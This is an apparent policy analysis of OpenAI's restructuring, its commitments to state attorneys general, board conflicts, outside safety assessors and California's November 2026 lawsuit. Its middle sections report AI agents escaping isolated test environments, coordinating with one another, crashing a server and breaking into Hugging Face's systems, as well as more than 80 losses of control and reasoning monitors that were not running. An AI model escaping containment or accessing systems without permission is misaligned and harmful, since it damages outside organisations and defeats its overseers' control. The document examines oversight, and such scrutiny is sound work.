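The missing word doesn't release the directors from considering safety, either. It's hard to see how an unsafe AGI could benefit all of humanity, and other documents explicitly include safety in the mission. Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), which sets terms for OpenAI investors, describes the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits everyone. Delaware's attorney general described it in Delaware News (2025) as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". A judge who found the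 certificate ambiguous could consider such documents.

In their September 2025 letter, both attorneys general also treated safety as part of the mission and said their offices would enforce it, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). Ebrahim is right that an explicit reference to safety would make enforcement simpler, but goes too far in treating its absence as proof that the board has abandoned safety.

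An investigation of how the wording changed might find more. If a lawyer copied the sentence from the certificate to make the documents consistent, there would be little to object to. If emails showed that executives wanted to weaken lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety, an attorney general could use the change as evidence of their motives in a later case about a dangerous release. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether Bonta knew about the new wording when he signed the memorandum.

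The wording is also poor evidence of results. Not for Private Gain cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it spent testing models for safety, and Ebrahim cites a report that the company disbanded its "mission alignment" team. A regulator would learn more about OpenAI's conduct from either of these than from a missing adverb. It would also learn more from OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in September 2026, which suggests that the company has kept to its mission.

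### Company reports, board papers and whistleblowers

OpenAI Group's annual public report on its mission is the only regular public source meant to cover the mission as a whole, but the company writes the report and chooses what to measure. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the first report, including when the Safety and Security Committee had used its powers and how directors handled their divided loyalties. The group also asked for specific figures on the staff, money and technology available to the committee, which, if false, would be much easier to expose than a false claim to have supported the committee well.

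Board papers are better evidence because directors and managers prepare them while making decisions, not afterwards for the public. They can cover both safety and the wider mission. An attorney general can demand them, but a company can respond slowly or incompletely. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the two can't agree, the state may have to ask a judge to order the company to hand over more.

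Private lawsuits can also uncover evidence. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that during the Musk trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. They said testimony and documents from the trial showed that the company had abandoned its mission for profit.

The memorandum gives Bonta some grounds to reconsider, because his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him complete information. If the trial documents revealed a fact that OpenAI had withheld, he could argue that the company hadn't met that condition, but he would have to show that the fact mattered to his review.

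Whistleblowers can tell a regulator where to look. No company or agency selects them, and they can report on anything from skipped safety tests to a board's plans to drop part of the mission. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, said outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there. He had asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate when Altman had already publicly promised such access, and nobody had a good answer. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration.

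An employee usually sees only part of a decision, and one who was fired may have a grievance. Balesni's account is good evidence about the negotiations he saw but can't establish what the board knew. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers. This should make people more willing to come forward, although a researcher who owns valuable shares or hopes to get another job in the industry may still keep quiet.

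### Safety frameworks and state audits

SB 53 also requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reports. These frameworks turn general assurances about safety into specific commitments, but they don't cover other parts of a mission like OpenAI's, such as sharing the benefits of AGI with poor countries.

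Each company writes its own safety framework, and most have given themselves wide discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

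The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. They also scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework could score badly. But their findings show how little a regulator could prove with these documents. For example, a company that wrote that it may consider a pause would keep its word by considering one only briefly.

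SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain describes the new document as narrower and weaker. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators in the older document, but in the new one it says it "may solicit and obtain input".

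The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers models that it deploys externally. This gap is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, so the promises that matter most to a regulator may not be the strongest ones OpenAI has made.

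Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. Auditors could be very useful if they can examine internal records, since a published framework can't show whether staff followed it. Their usefulness will also depend heavily on who selects them, because even a formally independent firm will have a reason to be lenient if the developer can replace it after a critical report.

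### Auditors and assessors whom the company chooses

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump to "self-police" AI development. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to test them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. As CityNews describes it, the accord leaves each company to arrange its own audit and covers the companies' controls, not their missions. If an attorney general could obtain an auditor's report, it could still help prove that directors knew about a weakness.

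OpenAI has linked its programme of embedded assessors to the accord. In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it had chosen. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the four organisations could see some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Their access varies considerably from one organisation to another.

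| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI selecting the staff they can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and on agreed terms |
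| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These arrangements let assessors see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for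 this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

In many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A company has legitimate reasons to vet people who will see its most valuable secrets, but the same power would let it keep out a researcher who had embarrassed it.

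The publication rules let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so an attorney general would at least know where to direct a subpoena.

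Time is another problem. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." Apollo's four months should allow much more careful work.

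Even a thorough assessment would cover only part of the mission. Zvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects mostly examine how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and safeguards work. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would come closer to examining the company's decision-making because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. Nobody is assessing whether OpenAI shares the benefits of its technology widely. A model could pass every safety test even if OpenAI sold it only to a few rich customers.

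An attorney general could hire experts to investigate these questions independently. But the Foundation has agreed to pay only for experts who review major transactions. If Bonta wanted engineers to find out whether directors had ignored a safety warning, his office would probably have to pay them itself unless it won a lawsuit.

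## What did the first year of OpenAI's agreements show?

OpenAI has kept most of the publicly verifiable promises it made to the attorneys general. Its nonprofit still appoints the company's board, and two of the nonprofit's directors now have no seat on that board, up from one. But the first annual report on the mission seems to be overdue, and the public knows very little about how the nonprofit supervises safety. That lack of information became a serious problem in July 2026, when AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. California sued OpenAI in November under laws that apply to any business.

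### The record, term by term

The most complete check so far is a September 2026 update by Not For Private Gain (2026), which assessed 20 terms. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI had met eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three potentially broken and the other four partly met, unclear or not yet due.

The group isn't neutral, since it opposed the restructuring and three of the update's five authors work for LASST, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack later the same month. But it documents its claims carefully and gives OpenAI credit in several places. The table extends the group's evidence to early December, and some of the table's judgments about the terms differ from the group's.

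| Promise | What is public | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | Both are in San Francisco | Yes |
| Foundation controls the company through Class N shares | It still holds the shares and appoints the directors | Yes |
| Company and Foundation share an unchanged mission | No sign of a change to either certificate | Yes |
| Publish the Charter | It is on OpenAI's website, including the promise to assist a safer rival | Yes |
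| Foundation directors serve the mission and use its assets for it | Board discussions are private | Cannot be judged |
| Foundation approves major changes and gives California 21 days' notice of some | No sign of any such change | Not yet tested |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the certificate, but board papers are private | On paper |
| Contract gives the Safety and Security Committee an approval right | OpenAI hasn't published the contract | Cannot be judged |
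| Committee's chair stays off the company's board | Zico Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board | Yes |
| Committee can require safety measures or halt a release | Kolter testified about two formal requests for delay | Yes |
| Keep reducing risks to teenagers and others | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, but at least eight states are suing over harm to users | Cannot be judged, because the term sets no standard |
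| Company gives the Foundation staff and resources free of charge | The agreement is private, and there is no sign of staff for oversight | Cannot be judged |
| Second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 | Yes for Delaware, arguable for California |
| Most company directors are independent | Only Sam Altman is an employee, but five others have business ties | By OpenAI's own count |
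| Conflict policies and three committees of independent directors | OpenAI hasn't said who sits on the committees | Cannot be judged |
| Public report on the mission at least once a year | None seems to have appeared | Apparently not |
| Regular meetings with California's attorney general | Neither side has described them | Cannot be judged |
| Annual training for people on both boards | OpenAI hasn't said whether it took place | Cannot be judged |

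Most of the terms that outsiders can't judge concern private documents or meetings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a right to see the committee's contract and can ask about the rest. His office may already know whether OpenAI has kept these promises.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics who wrote to Bonta in May, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also says OpenAI removed safety from its mission, but it bases this on the wording of a tax return, and the mission in the certificate hasn't changed. Its evidence about staff is more useful. It counts four safety teams that OpenAI closed over roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. At least some of the others must have closed before the agreements existed.

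### The second nonprofit-only director

In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The Foundation then had ten directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Christiano to the Foundation's board but not the company's. The Foundation said he would also join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

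The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's wording. But the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) calls for a "current" director, and Christiano wasn't one when OpenAI signed it.

OpenAI's description of the deal suggests that the company originally meant to move an existing director. It wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition to serving exclusively" on the Foundation's board, and a newcomer would have no earlier role to transition from. But "current" could also mean anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

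The choice of reading affects how much the two boards overlap. Seven of the eight Foundation directors sat on both boards when the restructuring closed, and nine of eleven do now. If OpenAI had also moved an existing director, the number would be eight. Either way, people who help run the company would hold a large majority on the board that supervises it.

Christiano is nonetheless a stronger appointment than the agreements required. Until 2021, he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as people intend, and he has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. His views on AI risk also give him little reason to approve a dangerous model. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic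 and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years.

Some readers of Christiano's statement doubted that he would speak out if the committee failed. When one asked, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and had never said so publicly. He also said that he owns no OpenAI shares. The government also loses some of his help through the appointment, because he has kept his advisory post there but will stay out of all its model evaluations.

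### Two delays of uncertain date

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also led to delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that the company takes the committee seriously. The delays held, unlike the 2023 dismissal of Altman, which OpenAI's board could not sustain. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when the delays happened or why. The committee has had its current powers since September 2024, so one or both delays could predate the agreements.

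The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority even when a delay was expensive, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that cost little. A list of the models, the length of each delay and the reason for it would settle the question without revealing trade secrets.

### Plenty of staff for grants, none visible for oversight

The committee's members are part-time directors, so they need other people to read test results and question engineers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to do this. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier.

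Those hires mainly give money away. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists heads of life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy, plus a chief financial officer and a director of operations. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, has the role closest to a safety post. His resilience programme covers model safety, young users and biological threats. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

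Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He indicated that it didn't, and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". His answer is fair as a reply about research, but worrying if he meant it as a full account of what the Foundation does, because the attorneys general accepted the restructuring on the basis that the Foundation would check the company's safety decisions.

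Not For Private Gain rates the company's duty to provide staff and resources as potentially broken, but the evidence doesn't support that rating. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what the company must provide. If the board never asked for staff to help the committee, the company hasn't broken its duty, and the Foundation's own directors are responsible for the failure.

The Foundation's grants started very small but are growing quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. Most of this wealth is in a private company's stock, so the Foundation can't simply spend it.

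In March 2026 the Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It had already committed $25 billion in October 2025 without saying when it would spend the money. Spending that much at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. This pace is odd given that Altman, the company's chief executive, told an interviewer in August that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

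Some of the Foundation's money may also be covering the company's own costs. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain says that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's grant mostly saved the company money.

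### The missing mission report

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the natural deadline for OpenAI Group's first annual report on the mission was a year later. OpenAI hadn't published the report by September 2026, and there was still no sign of it in early December.

The annual report matters because it is the main term that gives ordinary people information, and because the first year included the most serious safety failure that OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI could say that the memorandum sets no exact date, and that a report before the end of 2026 would still be annual. A delay of a few weeks would matter little if the report is thorough.

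OpenAI has published a lot about that failure and others. In September it began disclosing cases in which its models behaved in unexpected or unauthorised ways, starting with six reports. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* gives no overall rate, because OpenAI said the cases were individual examples and didn't show how often such behaviour occurs. These disclosures help researchers study the models, but a report on the mission would also need to explain what the directors did about the problems.

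### The Hugging Face incident

From May to July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems found ways out of environments that were supposed to isolate them. In July, they attacked Hugging Face for around two and a half days and reached some of the company's private code. OpenAI realised only about a week later that its own models were responsible, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

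OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to intervene. In May, one team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but didn't understand why it mattered. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. The company has since acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning hadn't been running on these evaluations.

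The public doesn't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings before the attack. The committee has authority over safety practices in both developing and releasing models, so it could have required OpenAI to monitor every evaluation. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed.

The agreements may have left a gap here. As chair, Kolter receives the same information as the company's directors. If engineers decide that a test can continue and nobody tells the company's board, he has no automatic right to hear about it. He can ask questions, but he has to know what to ask. Staff working for the committee inside the company could notice such decisions much sooner.

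The incident also shows why the power to halt a release isn't enough, because the agents did their damage before OpenAI had released the most capable model involved. A reader of Christiano's statement similarly argued that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally. The public still doesn't know whether the committee's approval rights cover training or internal use.

Not For Private Gain says the incident calls into question whether OpenAI's directors considered only the mission, as the certificate requires. That's a reasonable question, but the incident is weak evidence because engineers can make bad decisions without any director weighing safety against profit. To show that directors broke the rule, an attorney general would need something like a board paper comparing the danger of a test with the cost of stopping it.

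Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems during testing. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together and because OpenAI noticed signs of trouble early but didn't fix the problem properly. OpenAI's charity failed to prevent the accident despite having strong powers on paper. Still, it is harder to blame OpenAI's legal structure when milder accidents of the same kind happened at companies without such a charity.

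OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, provides better evidence of neglect. OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year, but in September 2026 the current version was 17 months old. That version didn't mention that OpenAI now consisted of a charity and a company, or that the committee could halt a release. OpenAI had also said it would update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, but it had not finished the update when it gave its Astra model that rating for hacking ability.

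OpenAI did slow down after the attack. In August it paused many of Astra's training and testing workloads until they met stricter security standards. In an essay on 30 November, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The mission-only rule should produce decisions like this. Readers could better judge the agreements' effect if OpenAI disclosed whether the committee had demanded the pause or managers had chosen it.

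### Directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and customers

The Musk trial revealed how much business OpenAI does with companies in which its leaders have personal interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* and Not For Private Gain list these main examples.

| Person | Outside interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, chief executive and director | A stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company | Talks about selling it power |
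| Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo | Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the California memorandum |
| Taylor, chair of both boards | Chief executive of Sierra | Builds chatbots using OpenAI's models |
| D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | A major customer through its Poe service |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi, director | Global Infrastructure Partners | Partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
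| Vélez and Vince, directors | Lead Nubank and BNY | Business customers |

Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, most of it in Helion. In all, six of OpenAI Group's nine directors have some commercial tie to OpenAI or its market. If every tie counted against a director's independence, only three would be independent, and the company would be breaking its promise of an independent majority.

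OpenAI's position is that these ties don't count against a director's independence. Its description of the board lists Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent. The position is easy to defend for some directors. Vince's bank buys OpenAI's products, but it would hardly gain from a reckless model release.

An investment in a supplier is more troubling, because someone who owns part of a company that sells OpenAI chips or electricity gains when OpenAI trains more and bigger models. If the Foundation's directors had to decide whether to slow down for safety, Altman and D'Angelo would each have a personal reason to say no, apart from anything they hope to earn from OpenAI itself.

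The *OpenAI Report Card* calls these deals a pattern of self-dealing, but the ownership stakes alone don't prove that. Delaware judges would ask whether directors with no interest in Cerebras approved the contract after learning who owned Cerebras shares, and whether the price was fair. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy should answer part of this, but the company hasn't disclosed the policy's details. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

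### California's lawsuit

In September, Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and he sued in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times dates his subpoena to September, and IBTimes UK dates it to October. Both may be right, since the complaint refers to more than one subpoena.

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. California alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, arguing that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe tests.

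The California Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI reported 80 losses of control, but nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks, so his wording could mislead. Some of the incidents may have been trivial. It's also unclear how many tests OpenAI ran, so the count doesn't measure how often its safeguards fail.

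California says it can't tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them. It also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI's earlier conduct gives the complaint about secrecy some support. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a disused German wiki that spring but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

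If the accusation is true, it also reflects badly on the 2025 agreement. The agreement's regular meetings were supposed to keep Bonta's office informed, but his lawyers still resorted to subpoenas, which they say didn't get them what they needed either.

The state also quotes a warning about a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement about joining the Foundation's board, so California is apparently using a Foundation director's warning in a case against the Foundation.

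California wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

It seeks penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on what a judge counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost each defendant $200,000. If the judge instead counted every person OpenAI misled, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Anything the Foundation paid would come from charitable assets, which Bonta's office is supposed to protect. The order to change OpenAI's testing would probably do more for the public than either sum.

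OpenAI objects to being singled out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. Those efforts could persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they don't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public before the attack.

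Other authorities are using consumer law. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was secure. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic for a consumer protection investigation.

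At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. The Florida Attorney General, for example, alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market ahead of users' safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts.

### Why not sue under charity law?

Neither of California's two claims is for breach of charitable trust or breach of the 2025 memorandum, even though California is one of only two states that can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose, and Bonta had described safety as part of that purpose. The state might still bring in charity law, because an unfair competition claim can rely on a violation of another law. But it doesn't need to, since the same two claims would work against a company with no mission.

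Bonta may simply have chosen the easier case. Under consumer law, he doesn't have to overcome the deference that judges give a charity's directors. The lawsuit can also lead to penalties and court orders against the company itself, which the memorandum doesn't provide for.

Lack of evidence could be another reason. A charity case would depend heavily on what the directors knew, and California says OpenAI has withheld even basic information about the incidents. The lawsuit gives the state another way to demand documents. If they showed that directors had ignored warnings, Bonta could later bring a stronger charity claim. The memorandum wouldn't prevent this, since both sides reserved their rights in other litigation.

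He may also have wanted a case that other states could copy. Iowa can't enforce the purpose of a Delaware charity based in California, but it can use its own consumer law. A ruling that unsafe testing is a public nuisance could also apply to Anthropic, Meta or any other developer whose agents escape.

A less flattering possibility is that Bonta avoided suing for breach of the memorandum because that would draw attention to whether he should have accepted it, only a year after he said it would make OpenAI prioritise safety. Or a different team may have taken the case and used the laws it knows best, since Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, isn't among the lawyers listed on the complaint.

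Whatever the reason, the choice limits what the state can achieve. A judge who finds a public nuisance can order OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its tests, but replacing Foundation directors who failed to supervise the company would almost certainly require a claim under charity law.

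## What is gained and lost when a nonprofit becomes a business?

Since its restructuring, OpenAI has attracted more than $130 billion in new investment and begun paying its staff in ordinary shares. Its charity gave up the right to manage the business and to collect all profits above the caps on investors' returns, in exchange for shares worth $130 billion. Outsiders can't tell whether that was a fair price, because OpenAI has never published the caps. Even if the price was fair, the charity must still pursue its mission, which is a separate legal requirement.

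### Money for computers and shares for staff

By late 2024, OpenAI had raised an estimated $20 billion or more under the capped structure, according to Chan Loui. It raised another $40 billion in April 2025, but under terms that it might have to return half if it didn't restructure by the end of the year. The deal closed two months before the deadline. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank then completed a $41 billion investment.

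Much larger sums followed. In March 2026, OpenAI announced $122 billion in commitments from investors at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). In November, it reportedly raised $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026).

OpenAI does seem to need the money. It is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At the 2026 rate, the $40 billion from April 2025 would last less than eleven months.

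It's harder to say how much of the new money OpenAI owes to its new legal form. Investors were investing heavily in AI companies of every kind in 2026. Some of the improvement also came from the end of limits that OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft had placed on how it could raise capital. Fortune reports that Microsoft lifted those limits as part of the October 2025 deal. In principle, Microsoft could have lifted them without any change to the charity's rights, though it would presumably have wanted something else in return.

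The gain for staff is clearer. OpenAI used to pay them partly in profit participation units, which were capped shares of future profits. According to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), the units became ordinary equity in the restructuring, and OpenAI switched to standard restricted stock units in January 2026. An engineer with an offer from Google could look up its share price, but the value of a capped unit depended on payout limits that OpenAI kept private.

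The charity lost its authority over ordinary business decisions, and the attorneys general lost the supervision that came with it. The new structure also changed the charity's financial incentives. Press reports in 2023 put its share of the business at about 2 percent, apart from its right to profits above the caps. A safety delay that cut OpenAI's value by $20 billion would have cost the charity about $400 million, as long as profits stayed below the caps. With a 26 percent stake, the same delay would cost it $5.2 billion. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presents this link as an advantage, because the charity will have more to give away if the company succeeds. But it also gives the charity a strong financial reason not to slow the company down.

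Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, raised a different objection. In December 2024 it urged California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion, arguing that allowing it would encourage startups to operate as tax-exempt charities until they were ready to make money. The tax advantage was small for OpenAI. Donors gave it roughly $130 million, so even if they had saved 40 cents in tax on every dollar, the public would have contributed only about $52 million. Being a charity probably helped OpenAI much more by attracting researchers who might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

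### Why a fair price doesn't settle the question of purpose

Suppose a charity sells a nature reserve to a mining company for its full market value and spends the money on opera. The charity hasn't been cheated, but neither the land nor the money now protects wildlife. A valuation can show that the price was fair, but not that the charity was entitled to change what its property was for.

Changing a charitable purpose normally requires cy pres. A court first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court looks for a purpose close to the original. Chan Loui points out that these limits apply to assets already devoted to the old purpose, so a charity has more freedom with money it raises later.

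*OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, Bloomberg Law, 2025) applies this test to OpenAI's December 2024 plan. OpenAI's purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, is neither illegal nor impossible. It isn't wasteful either, because a purpose is wasteful when a charity has far more money than the purpose needs, and OpenAI was complaining that it had too little. The only remaining ground was impracticability, which has no precise definition and which courts rarely find.

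OpenAI's best argument was that investors would no longer fund AGI research under a charity's control. Chan Loui and Horwitz answered that the charity's purpose was to protect humanity, not to reach AGI first. OpenAI could still pursue that purpose if tighter finances slowed its AI development, and some experts on AI risk thought the charity was meant to bring about a slower pace.

This answer is strong, but it weakens if the charity's laboratory falls far behind its rivals, because the charity may then have little influence over how AGI turns out. At some point, a lack of capital would make it impracticable to protect humanity by running an AI company. OpenAI was far from that point in early 2025, when investors valued it at $300 billion.

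OpenAI also had a way to avoid the test. According to Chan Loui, the company's position appeared to be that it was changing only the charity's activities, and that the charity would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. A charity with a general purpose could plausibly argue this, but OpenAI's purpose is much more specific, and the plan to fund health care, education and science had little to do with AGI.

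The result might have been different if the plan had been to fund AI safety research. OpenAI's certificate includes "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" in its purpose, and also mentions work on safety policy and the effects of AI on society. A charity that spent billions on these would arguably be keeping to its purpose, so it wouldn't need cy pres, though critics would still have objected to the loss of control.

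No court applied the test to OpenAI. Under the final deal, the charity kept its mission and its power to appoint the company's board, so the attorneys general could treat the deal as a reorganisation of the charity's assets with no change of purpose. OpenAI may well have given up the December plan partly to avoid having to prove impracticability to a judge.

Chan Loui and Horwitz also say that a charity that does give up control should get fair market value, including compensation for the control itself, and enough cash to operate. They add that most of its directors should have no financial interest in the company or its partners, and that its new work should include monitoring AI companies, among them OpenAI.

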